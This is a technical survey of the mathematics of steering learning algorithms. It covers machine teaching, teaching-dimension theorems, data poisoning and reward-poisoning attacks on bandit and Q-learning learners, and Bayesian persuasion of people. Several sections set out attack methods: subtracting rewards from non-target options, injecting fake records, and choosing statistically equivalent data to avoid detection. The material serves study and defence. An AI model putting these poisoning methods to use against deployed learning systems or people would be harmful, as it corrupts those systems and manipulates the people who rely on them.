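# Formal limits on steering a known learning algorithm, and whether they apply to people

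## What it means to steer a learning algorithm

A learning algorithm is a procedure that changes its internal state in response to data. For example, a spam filter adjusts its threshold as new mail comes in, and a recommendation system revises its estimate of what a viewer likes after every click. Someone who controls part of that data has some influence over the state the algorithm reaches, and if they also know its learning rule, they can calculate the effect of each input before supplying it. Steering a learning algorithm means using that knowledge to choose inputs that bring it to a particular result.

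Several research fields study steering under different names. In machine teaching, a teacher looks for the smallest set of examples that will lead a student to the right answer. In data poisoning, an attacker adds false examples to the training data, and in reward poisoning the attacker alters the rewards a learner receives. Game theorists ask how much a player can earn against an opponent whose learning rule the player knows. Economists who work on Bayesian persuasion ask how far a sender can move a receiver's beliefs by choosing what evidence to show.

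The mathematics of teaching a learner and of attacking one is similar enough to share one vocabulary. The optimizer chooses the inputs. The learner is the algorithm or person whose state changes with each input. The target is the model, policy, choice or belief that the optimizer wants the learner to end up with. The budget is the limit on what the optimizer may do, such as a number of examples or a total change in reward. The equations do not include the optimizer's motives. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) treats a geologist picking rock samples for students and an attacker writing emails to shift a spam filter's threshold as instances of the same problem.

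### Steering as a control problem

Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning*, put the problem in the language of control theory, the mathematics behind autopilots and thermostats. At step t the learner has a state x(t). The optimizer supplies an input u(t) from a permitted set, and the learner's update rule f produces the next state:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

In gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, the learner's state is a list of numerical weights, an input is one training example, and f moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error on that example. The optimizer looks for the sequence of inputs with the lowest total cost, which is the sum of a running cost at every step and a final cost. The running cost can be a constant 1, so that it counts the steps, or it can grow with the distance between the doctored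 input and a clean one, which stands in for the risk of detection. The final cost depends on the model the learner ends up with. It can be infinite for every model except the exact target, or it can rise gradually with distance from the target.

The optimizer's goal is often a certain behaviour from the learner, whatever the learner's internal numbers are. In Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent has an internal state, and a policy turns that state into an action. Many states can produce the same behaviour, which makes the optimizer's job easier because any of them will do. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that keeps a table of scores for its actions. Their attacker succeeds with any table in which a desired action has the top score, whatever the other entries are. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues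 (2026), in *GenCtrl*, apply the same scheme to conversations with language models. The model's weights stay fixed and only the conversation changes, so the state is the text so far, the inputs are the user's prompts, and the behaviour is some measurable property of the reply, such as its length or formality.

How much the optimizer knows about f matters a great deal, as a small example from Zhu and colleagues shows. A teacher wants a student to learn the line y = 2x and may show one point. If the student fits lines by ordinary least squares, the point (1, 2) is enough. If the student instead uses ridge regression, which shrinks estimates towards zero, with a shrinkage weight of 0.5, the same point yields a slope of 2/1.5, about 1.33. A teacher who knows the weight can show (1, 3), which is not on the line, and the student will learn a slope of exactly 2. A teacher who does not know the weight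 cannot produce that exact slope with any finite set of examples, but can reduce the uncertainty by asking the student for predictions along the way.

An optimizer is adaptive if it observes the learner's current state and uses it to choose the next input, and non-adaptive otherwise. Most of this literature assumes that the learner applies f to whatever data arrives, as if nobody had selected it.

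### Reach, time and cost

A limit on steering can concern whether a target is reachable at all, how many steps it takes to reach, or what resources are needed to reach it. A limit of one kind need not imply a limit of another, but a result about one is often mistaken for a result about another.

*A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning Part II* (Okanohara, 2026) gives a minimal example in which a learner's state consists of two numbers, x and z, both starting at 0. Inputs can move x but not z. The targets (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally far away, yet the learner can reach (1, 0) but never (0, 1), however much time or effort is allowed. Now suppose inputs can move both numbers, but x responds weakly, with a gain of a. Define energy as the squared size of the input added up over the available time, τ. Reaching (0, 1) then takes energy 1/τ, and reaching (1, 0) takes 1/(τa²), which is a hundred times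 as much when the gain is 0.1. Both targets are reachable for every positive gain, but the energy needed to reach (1, 0) grows without limit as the gain shrinks. Doubling τ halves the energy needed for either target. A claim that a target is unreachable therefore has to specify the permitted inputs, the deadline and the energy limit.

Restrictions on which inputs are available can matter as much as how strong the inputs are. If every available example pushes the state right or up, no mixture of them moves it left, even though the two directions span the plane. An optimizer who can only add true examples to a data set is often in this position.

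*An Optimal Control Approach to Sequential Machine Teaching* (Lessard, Zhang and Zhu, 2018) compares how many steps it takes to steer a learner when examples are chosen greedily and when they are planned ahead. The learner fits a linear model by gradient descent, and the optimizer must move its two weights from (0, 1) to (1, 0) using examples of limited size. A greedy optimizer, which always picks the example that brings the weights closest to the target at that step, needs 219 steps. A planned sequence takes what looks like a detour and arrives in 151. From two other starting points, planning reduced the count from 241 steps to 153 and from 310 to 259.

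Zhu and colleagues describe two forms of cost problem. In the first, the optimizer minimizes the cost of getting close enough to the target. In the second, it gets as close to the target as a fixed budget allows. Finding the smallest number of examples that suffices to teach a concept exactly is a problem of the first form, and the teaching dimension is based on that number.

### What a successful attack proves

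Suppose someone finds a sequence of inputs that brings a learner to the target 70% of the time. The best possible optimizer does at least that well, so 70% is a lower bound on what steering can achieve. A better sequence might reach 90%, so proving an upper bound requires an argument that covers every permitted sequence. For quantities to be minimized, such as the number of steps, an example gives an upper bound instead. Lessard and colleagues' sequence proves that 151 steps are enough, but showing that 150 are too few would require a separate proof.

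Failed attacks prove much less than successful ones. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) analyses this for attackers who reword a text to change a classifier's output. One successful rewording proves that the classifier can be fooled on that text, while a failed search rules out only the rewordings it tried. If the search fails on 300 independently drawn texts, one can conclude with 95% confidence that it would succeed on no more than about 1% of such texts, but a different search could succeed on far more.

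Random sampling has the same weakness, even with a guarantee. Cheng and colleagues prove how many sampled conversations it takes to map what a language model can be made to produce. With ten categories of output, about 104 samples are enough to find, with 95% confidence, every category that appears at least 5% of the time. The guarantee doesn't cover a category that one prompt in a thousand produces, and an optimizer would search for exactly that prompt.

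Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied a classifier that discards outliers before training. They computed both a strong attack and an upper bound on the damage from any attack in a broad family. When the task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, the attacks they considered left the error rate at 4% or less, even after adding poisoned examples equal to 30% of the clean data. The certified upper bound was 7%. The worst case lies between these two figures if their assumptions hold. The main assumption favours the defender, who is presumed to know the true centre of each class.

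### The simplest reward learner

A learner with a single number in memory is enough to show all of this at work. The number, V, is its estimate of how good some option is. Each time the learner takes the option and receives a reward r, it updates:

V becomes V + α(r − V)

The difference r − V is the prediction error, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that error the learner corrects after each reward. If V starts at 0, α is 0.3 and every reward is 1, the first reward moves V to 0.3. The second corrects 30% of the remaining error of 0.7 and brings V to 0.51. After n rewards V is 1 − 0.7ⁿ, which passes 0.8 at the fifth reward. With α = 0.1, V takes sixteen rewards to pass 0.8.

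If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the limits here are exact. The new V is always a weighted average of the old V and the reward, so V can never leave that range, and a target of 1.2 is unreachable. A larger reward always leaves a larger V, so no sequence raises V faster than a run of ones, and the minimum for reaching 0.8 is five steps. The smallest total reward that reaches 0.8 in five steps is about 4.56, which the optimizer achieves by giving 0.56 first and then four rewards of 1.

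The optimizer needs fewer rewards because recent ones weigh more. Suppose it can give five rewards of 1 over ten trials. Giving them in the first five trials leaves V at 0.14 at the end, since the five unrewarded trials that follow lower the estimate. Giving them in the last five leaves V at 0.83. The number of rewards is the same, so the whole difference comes from timing, which the optimizer can plan because it knows the update rule.

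To turn values into behaviour, give the learner two options, A and B, with a value for each, and let it choose by the softmax rule:

probability of A = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V_A − V_B)))

The values affect the learner's choices only through their difference, and the sensitivity β sets how strongly the learner responds to that difference. At β = 0 choices are random, and as β grows the learner picks the higher-valued option almost every time. In an example with β = 3, B's value stays at 0 while the optimizer rewards A.

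| Rewards of 1 for A | Value of A | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 0.30 | 71.1% |
| 2 | 0.51 | 82.2% |
| 3 | 0.66 | 87.8% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 92.4% |
| 10 | 0.97 | 94.9% |
| No limit | approaches 1 | approaches 95.3% |

The last row is an upper bound. Both values lie between 0 and 1, so their difference cannot exceed 1, and the probability of choosing A cannot exceed 1/(1 + e^(−3)), about 95%, under any reward schedule. Steady rewards can bring the probability arbitrarily close to this limit, so the bound cannot be tightened. A short run of choices may still all go to A by chance, because the bound limits only the probability.

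The ceiling depends on the assumptions. It is 73% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 5. The 95% figure no longer applies if the optimizer can give rewards of 2, because the values then leave the range, or if the learner's sensitivity rises with experience. *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation* (2026) analyses softmax learners whose β grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, and for them the ceiling rises slowly towards 100%.

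### Q-learning, exploration and regret

Most reward learners face more than one situation, and their actions affect which situation comes next. Q-learning handles this by storing a value Q for every pair of situation and action. The update has the same form as before, except that the learner adds γ times the best value available in the next situation to the immediate reward, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 two moves later counts for 0.81 now. With γ = 0, future rewards don't count, and the rule reduces to the one-value update.

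What theorists can prove depends on the discount factor γ. Suppose option A always gives a reward of 0.8 and B always gives 0.3, and an optimizer may shift each reward by at most Δ. A one-value learner's estimates settle within Δ of the true rewards, so the optimizer can make B look better permanently only if Δ is above 0.25, half the gap. Zhang and colleagues prove the general version for Q-learning, showing that the optimizer cannot enforce the target policy when Δ is below one threshold and can when it is above another. In this one-situation case with γ = 0, both thresholds equal 0.25. As γ grows they separate, and neither proof covers the values of Δ between them.

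A learner that always took its best-valued action might never discover a better one, so most algorithms explore. Under ε-greedy exploration, the learner picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest value. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the favoured action gets 95% of choices, the same as the softmax ceiling above. In Murphy's comparison, values of 5.05 and 4.95 produce the full 95% under ε-greedy choice but only 53% under softmax with β = 1. A small change in value can therefore completely switch which action an ε-greedy learner favours. Exploration also affects how quickly the learner can be steered, because an optimizer can reward only what the learner tries. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) includes an example in which ε-greedy Q-learning needs exponentially many episodes to learn.

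Regret measures how much more a learner would have earned by always playing the single action that was best in hindsight. Take two slot machines that pay out 1 with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. A learner that plays the poorer one 100 times in 1,000 gives up 0.6 each time on average, for an expected regret of 60. Good algorithms drive the average regret per round towards zero as rounds accumulate. A softmax learner with β fixed at 3 keeps playing the poorer machine about 14% of the time, even with accurate values, so its average regret does not approach zero. Making a learner's regret large is one possible aim for an optimizer, but Zhu points out that the option the optimizer is meant to promote need not be the worst one.

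### Beliefs, and people as learners

Some learners hold probabilities instead of reward estimates. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a prior, the probability it gives a claim before seeing evidence, and ends with a posterior, the probability afterwards. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a restaurant is good, and favourable reviews are twice as likely for good restaurants as for bad ones. One favourable review doubles the odds from 3:7 to 6:7, which raises the probability to 46%. A second raises it to 63%. This is also an update rule, with the current belief as the state and the reviews as inputs. An optimizer who chooses which reviews the person sees is steering it.

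Psychologists use the reward-learning equations to model human choices, and they call the value update the Rescorla–Wagner rule. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, explain the standard procedure, which is to record a person's choices between slot machines and then find the α and β that best account for them. How well people fit such models has to be tested, but an optimizer can at least plan against a fitted model.

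Steering someone's choices is different from steering their beliefs, though. Wilson and Collins describe a model of habit that has no reward estimates. It tracks how often the person has recently picked each option and makes repetition more likely. An optimizer could get a person who fits this model to choose the left machine nine times in ten without changing what they think it pays. Someone may also come to believe that the left machine is better and still try the right one now and then, as the softmax rule predicts.

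## Theorems on how few examples a teacher needs

In 1995, Goldman and Kearns defined the teaching dimension to measure how many examples a well-informed teacher needs to convey a target rule. Their learner starts with a list of possible rules and crosses out every rule that conflicts with an example. Each rule, or concept, assigns yes or no to every item in some domain, and the whole list is the concept class. A teaching set for a concept is a set of labelled examples that fits that concept and no other in the class. The teaching dimension of the class is the size of the smallest teaching set for the concept that needs the most examples. That many examples are enough for every target, and at least one target needs them all.

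A single hard concept can make the teaching dimension of a class large. Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles (2019), in *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching*, describe a class in which each concept labels at most one item a yes. With 100 items, one example ("item 37 is a yes") is enough to identify any concept that has a yes. The concept with no yes needs 100 examples, because after 99 noes the last item could still be a yes. The teaching dimension is therefore 100.

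The labels only have to agree with the target concept, which may be false. If the learner has no other data, an optimizer that writes its own labels can teach a false concept from the class with as few examples as a true one.

### The threshold example

Zhu and colleagues compare teaching with two other ways of learning. The learner has to find a threshold between 0 and 1, where numbers at or above the threshold are a yes and numbers below it are a no. Suppose it must find the threshold to within 0.001.

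If the examples arrive at random, the learner needs about 1,000 of them, because n random points leave gaps of about 1/n. If it can choose which numbers to ask about, it can halve the remaining interval each time and finish in about 10 questions. A teacher who knows the threshold needs two examples, a no just below it and a yes just above it, at most 0.001 apart. One example is not enough, because every threshold on one side of it remains possible. For a general error ε, the learner needs about 1/ε random examples, about log(1/ε) questions of its own choosing, or 2 examples from a teacher.

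Some learners are easier to teach because of how they choose among the rules that fit. A hard-margin support vector machine picks the boundary with the widest gap between the yes and no examples, so two well-placed points can teach it any flat boundary in any number of dimensions. A learner that only ruled out inconsistent boundaries would still have infinitely many left after those two points. Other targets need more points as the dimension grows. Zhu and colleagues use d + 1 points to teach a bell-shaped distribution in d dimensions to a learner that computes the sample mean and covariance.

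### Why teaching needs a rule against collusion

A learner that knows it has a teacher can infer more from an example than its label. The two could number all the items and concepts beforehand and agree that item 5 stands for concept 5. One example would then be enough to teach any concept, so we could learn nothing about the concepts from the number of examples needed.

In 1996, Goldman and Mathias proposed the most widely used rule against such codes. The examples must carry the target's labels, and a learner that identifies a concept from its teaching set must give the same answer after seeing any further examples that fit the concept. The numbering code breaks this rule because a second item would indicate a second concept.

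Kirkpatrick and colleagues worked out the fewest examples that any scheme can use under the rule. In their terms, two concepts clash if each fits the other's teaching set. If two concepts clash, both fit the combined teaching sets, so the rule would require the learner to give two different answers to the same data. If no two concepts clash, at most one concept can fit the data and have its whole teaching set appear in it, so the learner can look for that concept. The schemes that obey the rule are therefore exactly those without clashes. The no-clash teaching dimension is the smallest possible size of the largest teaching set in such a scheme.

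Four items in a ring give four concepts that each contain two neighbours: {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4} and {4, 1}. Under the original definition, each concept needs two examples, since "1 is a yes" fits both {1, 2} and {4, 1}. Under the no-clash definition, one is enough. The teacher shows 1 for {1, 2}, 2 for {2, 3}, 3 for {3, 4} and 4 for {4, 1}. The example for {1, 2} also fits {4, 1}, but the rule allows this because the example for {4, 1} does not fit {1, 2}. For any two concepts, at least one concept's example must rule out the other concept.

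The saving has limits. Suppose the learner must learn the answers to ten unrelated yes-or-no questions, and every pattern of answers is possible. The original teaching dimension is 10 and the no-clash dimension is 5. The no-clash dimension can't be lower because when two patterns differ on only one question, at least one of their teaching sets must include that question. Each pattern differs from ten others in this way, so the teaching sets must contain at least five examples on average.

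These savings depend on the learner's cooperation. In the class of 100 items, the no-clash dimension falls from 100 to 1 because the teacher can show the single yes if there is one and show nothing otherwise. This works only if the learner knows that seeing no examples means there is no yes. An optimizer steering an unsuspecting learner that only crosses out concepts would still need all 100 examples to teach that there is no yes.

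### Teaching and learning from random data

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the standard measure of how hard a class is to learn from random examples. It is the size of the largest set of items that the concepts in the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds have VC dimension 1. They can label a single number either yes or no, but no threshold labels 0.3 yes and 0.6 no.

| Concept class | Teaching dimension | No-clash dimension | VC dimension |
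|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on a grid | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| At most one yes among 100 items | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Neighbouring pairs in a ring of four | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| All answers to ten questions | 10 | 5 | 10 |

The original teaching dimension can be far above the VC dimension, as in the second row, or far below it. For example, if every concept labels yes an item that no other concept does, one example always suffices, however complicated the concepts are on the other items.

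Theorists suspect that the no-clash dimension never exceeds the VC dimension, a key open question according to Bhore, Khazaliya and Mc Inerney (2026) in *Non-Clashing Teaching in Graphs*. The known general bound is much weaker. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2017) proved in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Recursive Teaching Dimension of Finite VC Classes* that recursive teaching needs at most about 39.4d² − 3.6d examples for a class of VC dimension d. In recursive teaching, the teacher ranks the concepts in layers, and each teaching set has to rule out only the other concepts in the same or later layers. This method obeys the rule against collusion, so the bound also holds for the no-clash dimension. For d = 2, it guarantees only that about 150 examples are enough.

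Liu and Li (2026), in *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension*, offered a proof of the stronger inequality for finite classes. Their teacher searches every possible labelling of every set of d items for a labelled set that only one concept fits. That set becomes the concept's teaching set. The teacher then removes the concept and repeats the search among the rest. Two concepts can't clash, because whichever is removed first has a teaching set that no remaining concept fits. In Liu and Li's example, with ten concepts and VC dimension 2, the procedure finishes in four rounds.

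The proof needs at least one such labelled set in every round, but there isn't always one. Warmuth's class, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues list in full, is a counterexample. It has five items and ten concepts, which are 10001, 11000, 01100, 00110, 00011, 10101, 11010, 01101, 10110 and 01011, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The VC dimension is 2, so the teacher has to look for a labelled pair of items that only one concept fits. But every labelled pair fits two or three concepts, so the procedure cannot remove any of them. For example, no on both of the first two items fits 00110 and 00011.

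The argument would also imply, falsely, that the recursive teaching dimension never exceeds the VC dimension, because removing concepts round by round is a form of recursive teaching. Warmuth's class has a recursive teaching dimension of 3 and a VC dimension of 2, and according to *A Labelled Sample Compression Scheme* (2022), the recursive teaching dimension can be larger by a factor of 5/3. Warmuth's class is not a counterexample to the conjecture itself, since its no-clash dimension is 2.

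*On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs* (Khazaliya and Kuske, 2026) lists the general question as still open but settles it for one family of classes. The items are the points of a network that can be drawn without crossing lines, and each concept consists of a point and its direct neighbours. Two examples are always enough for such a class, down from five in an earlier result by Bhore and colleagues. Deciding whether one example is enough is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm can do it quickly for every large network.

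### The one-bit ceiling on a learner's own questions

A general argument about information explains the gap between 10 questions and 2 examples in the threshold problem. One bit is the amount of information that halves the remaining possibilities. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2027) applies this argument to a robot that learns what a person wants from pairs of demonstrations, with one in each pair marked as better.

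Suppose the learner asks a yes-or-no question and gives yes a probability of m. A yes leaves it with a fraction m of its possibilities, which is worth log₂(1/m) bits. A no is worth log₂(1/(1 − m)) bits. The average is

m log₂(1/m) + (1 − m) log₂(1/(1 − m))

The average information from a yes-or-no answer never exceeds 1 bit, and it equals 1 bit only when m, the probability of a yes, is one half. Asking a question with an unlikely yes doesn't raise the average. If m is 0.25, a yes gives 2 bits but comes only a quarter of the time, while a no gives 0.42 bits, so the average is 0.81 bits. A single answer can give more than one bit, but no way of choosing questions can average more than one bit per answer if the learner's probabilities are right.

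The ceiling exists because the learner must choose its question without knowing the answer. An optimizer that knows the target also knows the answer, so it can pick a comparison whose true answer the learner considered only 25% likely and deliver 2 bits for certain. If a learner has 1,024 equally likely thresholds and number 513 is correct, a "no" just below the target eliminates 512 of them, which is one bit. A "yes" at the target then eliminates all but one of the remaining 512, which is nine bits.

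How far above one bit an optimizer can go depends on the examples available. Mirenzi and Admoni show that if an optimizer can present any comparison, it can always reach at least one bit. Their learner's possibilities are directions in space, and a comparison cuts that space in two and discards one side. When the cut passes through the target, the optimizer may discard either side, and one of them must contain at least half of the possibilities. It can discard that side and tilt the cut very slightly to keep the target on the side that remains.

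Mirenzi and Admoni also prove a lower bound on the total information needed, whoever chooses the comparisons. The bound grows in proportion to the number of preference weights the robot has to learn. For 30 weights and an alignment of 0.8 with the true preferences, where 1 is perfect, their formula gives about 7 bits, so a learner that asks its own questions needs at least 7 rounds on average. In their simulations, such a learner needed far more, about 1.6 rounds per weight, or 48 for 30 weights. A teacher with an accurate picture of the learner needed about half as many. That result comes from one teaching method, and a better one might need fewer rounds. A teacher with an outdated picture of the learner loses part of the advantage.

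### Teaching a learner that moves in small steps

A learner that crosses out concepts ends up in the same place whatever order the examples come in. For gradient descent the order matters, and the optimizer has to plan a route. Lessard and colleagues state this as a shortest-time control problem. Each example moves the weights w of their linear model as follows:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η (w(t)·x(t) − y(t)) x(t)

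Here x is the example's list of features, y is its label, and η is the learning rate. The optimizer is given η and the starting weights. It must choose examples that bring the weights exactly to the target in the fewest steps, with the length of x and the size of y each at most 1. Solving this problem numerically gave the planned sequences described earlier, which were shorter than the greedy optimizer's from all three starting points.

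Greedy choice does badly because this learner moves more easily in some directions than in others. When the weights are near (1, 0), the largest possible step away from the origin is only an eighth as long as the largest step towards it. The greedy optimizer makes fast progress at first but reaches the horizontal axis too early, and then has to move slowly outwards along it to the target. The planned route avoids that slow stretch. Lessard and colleagues also set four problems in which the start and the target lay at right angles as seen from the origin, one twice as far out as the other, with all distances doubling from one problem to the next. In the smallest, planning took 148 steps and greedy choice 233. In the largest, planning took 346 and greedy choice 10,581, so the greedy count alone would overstate the difficulty of steering this learner about thirtyfold.

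Their main theoretical tool is Pontryagin's maximum principle, a condition that every fastest route must satisfy. They apply it to a smoothed version of the problem in which the learning rate is very small. This implies that some fastest route always stays in a flat plane containing the origin, the start and the target, even if the model has thousands of weights. Extra weights therefore don't by themselves make this learner slower to steer. The number of steps needed is roughly inversely proportional to the learning rate, η. Moving the weights from (0, 1) to (1, 0) takes 3 steps at η = 0.4, 75 at 0.02 and 1,499 at 0.001.

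The principle can rule out routes, but satisfying it does not prove that a route is the fastest. Lessard and colleagues found two routes from a start at (−2, 1) that satisfy it and take different times. They also warn that small numerical errors will build up and push a sequence computed in advance off course, so a practical optimizer would have to correct its path along the way.

### Outweighing a Bayesian learner's prior

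To steer a Bayesian learner, the optimizer's examples have to overcome its prior. Zhu (2013), in *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family*, has the optimizer choose a set of examples D that minimizes

−log p(θ* | D) + effort(D)

The first term is low when the learner's posterior favours the target θ*. The second measures the effort of teaching, for instance as a fixed amount per example.

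The calculation is simple when the prior is conjugate, meaning that the posterior has the same mathematical form and an update changes only a few numbers. In Zhu's notation, n examples change the prior's parameters from λ₁ and λ₂ to λ₁ + s and λ₂ + n, where s is the sum of the examples' sufficient statistics, the quantities through which the data affect the posterior. The prior therefore acts like λ₂ earlier examples.

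A learner estimating how often a coin lands heads, with a prior worth 8 heads in 10 flips, starts with an estimate of 80%. An optimizer that shows it only tails needs 30 of them to lower the estimate to 20%, since 8 heads in 40 flips is 20%. If the prior is worth 80 heads in 100 flips, the optimizer needs 300 tails. The number of tails needed is proportional to the weight of the prior, and no finite number of flips can lower the estimate to exactly 0%.

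The number of examples a teacher needs means little unless their values are limited, as coin flips are limited to heads or tails. If a learner is estimating an average and its prior is worth ten observations of 0, a single observation of 11 raises the estimate to 1. Zhu therefore limits examples to values between −1 and 1 in a problem where the learner must choose between two bell curves, centred at −1/4 and 1/4, that it initially considers equally likely. The best way to teach the left-hand curve is to repeat −1. With a penalty of 0.1 per example, the teacher should show it twice, which raises the learner's probability for that curve to 88%. With a penalty of 0.01, the teacher should show it five times, which raises the probability to 99%. With a penalty of 0.6, the teacher should show no examples, because the penalty for even one outweighs the benefit.

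The effort term can also represent the learner's weaknesses. Zhu returns to the threshold problem with a learner that has trouble telling similar items apart, and sets the effort at c divided by the distance between the two examples. The best distance is then c, and the teacher can no longer make the error arbitrarily small.

The data affect the learner only through n and s, so different sets of examples can have exactly the same effect. For a learner fitting a bell curve, s consists of the sum of the values and the sum of their squares. The values 0, 1 and 2 have a sum of 3 and a sum of squares of 5, as do infinitely many other sets of three numbers. An optimizer can choose among these sets to avoid attention without losing any influence.

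### Targets assumed to be reachable

Most of these theorems count the examples needed to reach a target and assume that the target is reachable. In a finite domain, a teacher that shows the label of every item can teach any concept in the class, so the teaching dimension cannot exceed the number of items. Zhu assumes that the target is among the hypotheses the learner considers, and if it isn't, he replaces it with the closest one that is. A Bayesian learner that gives a hypothesis zero probability will never come to believe it, whatever examples it sees.

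Restricted inputs can put a target out of reach here too. Suppose the optimizer in the threshold problem can show only examples labelled yes. Each one proves only that the threshold is no higher than a certain number, so every threshold below the target stays on the learner's list, however many examples the optimizer shows.

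## Theorems on steering learners through rewards

A learner that acts for rewards chooses what to try next, so an optimizer that controls only the rewards can respond only after each choice. The simplest case is the bandit problem, named after slot machines. In each of T rounds, the learner chooses one of K options and receives a noisy reward. Each option has a fixed average reward, which the learner does not know at the start. Psychologists give people the same task, and websites use bandit algorithms to choose news articles and advertisements.

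### Making the other options look worse

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) places an optimizer between a learner and its rewards. In each round, the optimizer sees which option the learner chose and the reward it produced, and may change that reward before the learner receives it. The paper measures the optimizer's effort by the total size of these changes. The optimizer succeeds if the share of rounds in which the learner chooses a suboptimal target option approaches 100% as the number of rounds grows.

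The optimizer can steer the learner toward the target by raising the target's rewards. If that works, the learner chooses the target in nearly every round, so the optimizer has to add reward in nearly every round, and the total added grows in proportion to T. Lowering the rewards of the other options requires a much smaller total change, because the optimizer has to intervene only when the learner tries one of them, and a good learner does that less and less often.

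Suppose the best option has an average reward of 0.8 and the target has an average reward of 0.3. An optimizer with access to these averages can subtract 0.6 whenever the learner chooses the best option, which lowers the average reward the learner receives from it to 0.2. A learner whose regret grows like log T over T rounds will then choose that option only about log T times, so the total amount subtracted also grows like log T. If the optimizer subtracts only 0.4, the best option still gives an average reward of 0.4, and the learner chooses it almost every time. A fixed subtraction works only if it is larger than the biggest gap in average reward between the target and a better option.

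The optimizer that Jun and colleagues designed has to estimate the averages from the rewards it sees. Each time the learner tries an option other than the target, the optimizer subtracts just enough from the reward to keep that option's recorded average safely below the target's. Jun and colleagues proved that this works with high probability against two standard learners. One is an ε-greedy learner whose exploration rate falls in proportion to 1/t. It tries each of the other options at random on the order of log T times, and each time the optimizer has to cancel that option's advantage over the target. The total amount it subtracts is therefore of order log T multiplied by the sum of the gaps.

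The other learner uses the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule. It gives every option a score and chooses the highest:

score = average reward so far + 3σ√(log t / N)

Here N is the number of times the learner has tried the option and σ measures the noise in the rewards. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which brings the learner back to options it has rarely tried. If the optimizer keeps an option's average at least m below the target's, the learner tries that option at most 2 + 9(σ²/m²) log T times. Over ten million rounds, this limit is about 147 tries when m = σ and 18 when m = 3σ, though the wider margin needs a larger change at each try.

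### The least that steering can cost

Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, proved lower bounds on the cost that hold for every optimizer.

Take an option that a UCB learner has tried N times. For the learner to prefer the target, the optimizer must have lowered the option's average by roughly its gap over the target plus its bonus, 3σ√(log T / N). Since the average covers N tries, the total reduction is N times as large:

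N × gap + 3σ√(N log T)

This is smallest at N = 1, so any optimizer must change the rewards by a total of at least order √(log T) to steer a UCB learner. The formula suggests that the optimizer can reach this minimum by making one large subtraction the first time the learner tries an option, so that the learner doesn't come back. If T is not known in advance, Zuo's optimizer widens its margin by 10% with each further try. The learner then tries each of the other options only about log log T times, and the total change is within log log T factors of the lower bound.

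An ε-greedy learner can't be put off in this way, because it explores at random however bad an option looks. It will try every option about log T times, and Zuo showed that steering it requires changing the rewards by a total of at least the gap times log T, up to a constant factor. Going from a thousand rounds to a million doubles log T but raises √(log T) by only 41%. Random exploration therefore increases the total change needed, though the total remains small.

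A single large subtraction may be easy to notice, and may be impossible if rewards are clicks or star ratings. Some optimizers can instead add fake records to the learner's data. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (2025) extends the analysis to Thompson sampling, in which the learner draws a plausible value for each option from its current beliefs and chooses the option with the highest draw. Once fake records have lowered an option's average to g below the target's, the learner tries that option only on the order of log T / g² more times. A stronger initial attack prevents even these tries.

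Fake records can't make the other options look worse than the target if the target's average reward is already close to the lowest possible. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026) studies this case for a UCB learner that starts with past data. The optimizer must also raise the target's average. Raising it to a height x above the lowest reward takes an amount of tampering proportional to x, say ax. The fake records needed against the other options add b/x², because the UCB bonus shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tries. The total, ax + b/x², is smallest when ax is twice b/x². The smallest attack therefore uses two thirds of its tampering to promote the target, whereas the attacks on unlimited rewards use none for this.

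### When the optimizer does not know the learner

*Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) gives the optimizer much less information. The optimizer knows only that the learner's regret grows no faster than T^α, for some α between 1/2 and 1. The learner receives losses between 0 and 1 instead of rewards, which may vary over time in any way.

The optimizer raises the loss to 1 whenever the learner chooses anything but the target, and leaves the target's losses alone. If the target's loss never exceeds 0.5, every other choice adds at least 0.5 to the learner's regret. A learner whose expected regret is at most 100 therefore makes at most 200 such choices on average. When the regret bound is of order T^α, so are the number of other choices and the total change to the losses. The optimizer relies entirely on the learner's performance guarantee, so it can steer a learner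 with a better guarantee by changing the losses less.

Ma and Zhou tested this on Exp3, a standard learner that gradually shifts its choice probabilities. When the target always had a loss of 0.5 and the alternative had none, the optimizer raised the target's share of choices over a million rounds from 1.5% to 98.5%, changing the losses by an average of 0.01 per round. When the target always had the maximum loss of 1, the optimizer also had to lower that loss slightly each time the learner chose it. The target's share rose from 0.8% to 92.4%, with an average change of 0.11 per round.

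They also proved that an optimizer that must succeed against every learner with regret of order T^α has to spend at least order T^α on some of them. The proof uses a version of Exp3 that learns slowly. If its step size is η, the expected number of times it chooses an option with a total loss of C is at least

T/K − ηTC

A step size of T^(−α) keeps the regret within order T^α. To make the learner abandon the option, C has to reach about T^α/K, and the optimizer has to supply all of it if the option has no losses of its own. With α = 1/2 and a million rounds, T^α is 1,000, while √(log T) is 3.7. An optimizer that doesn't know the learner can therefore have to supply much more.

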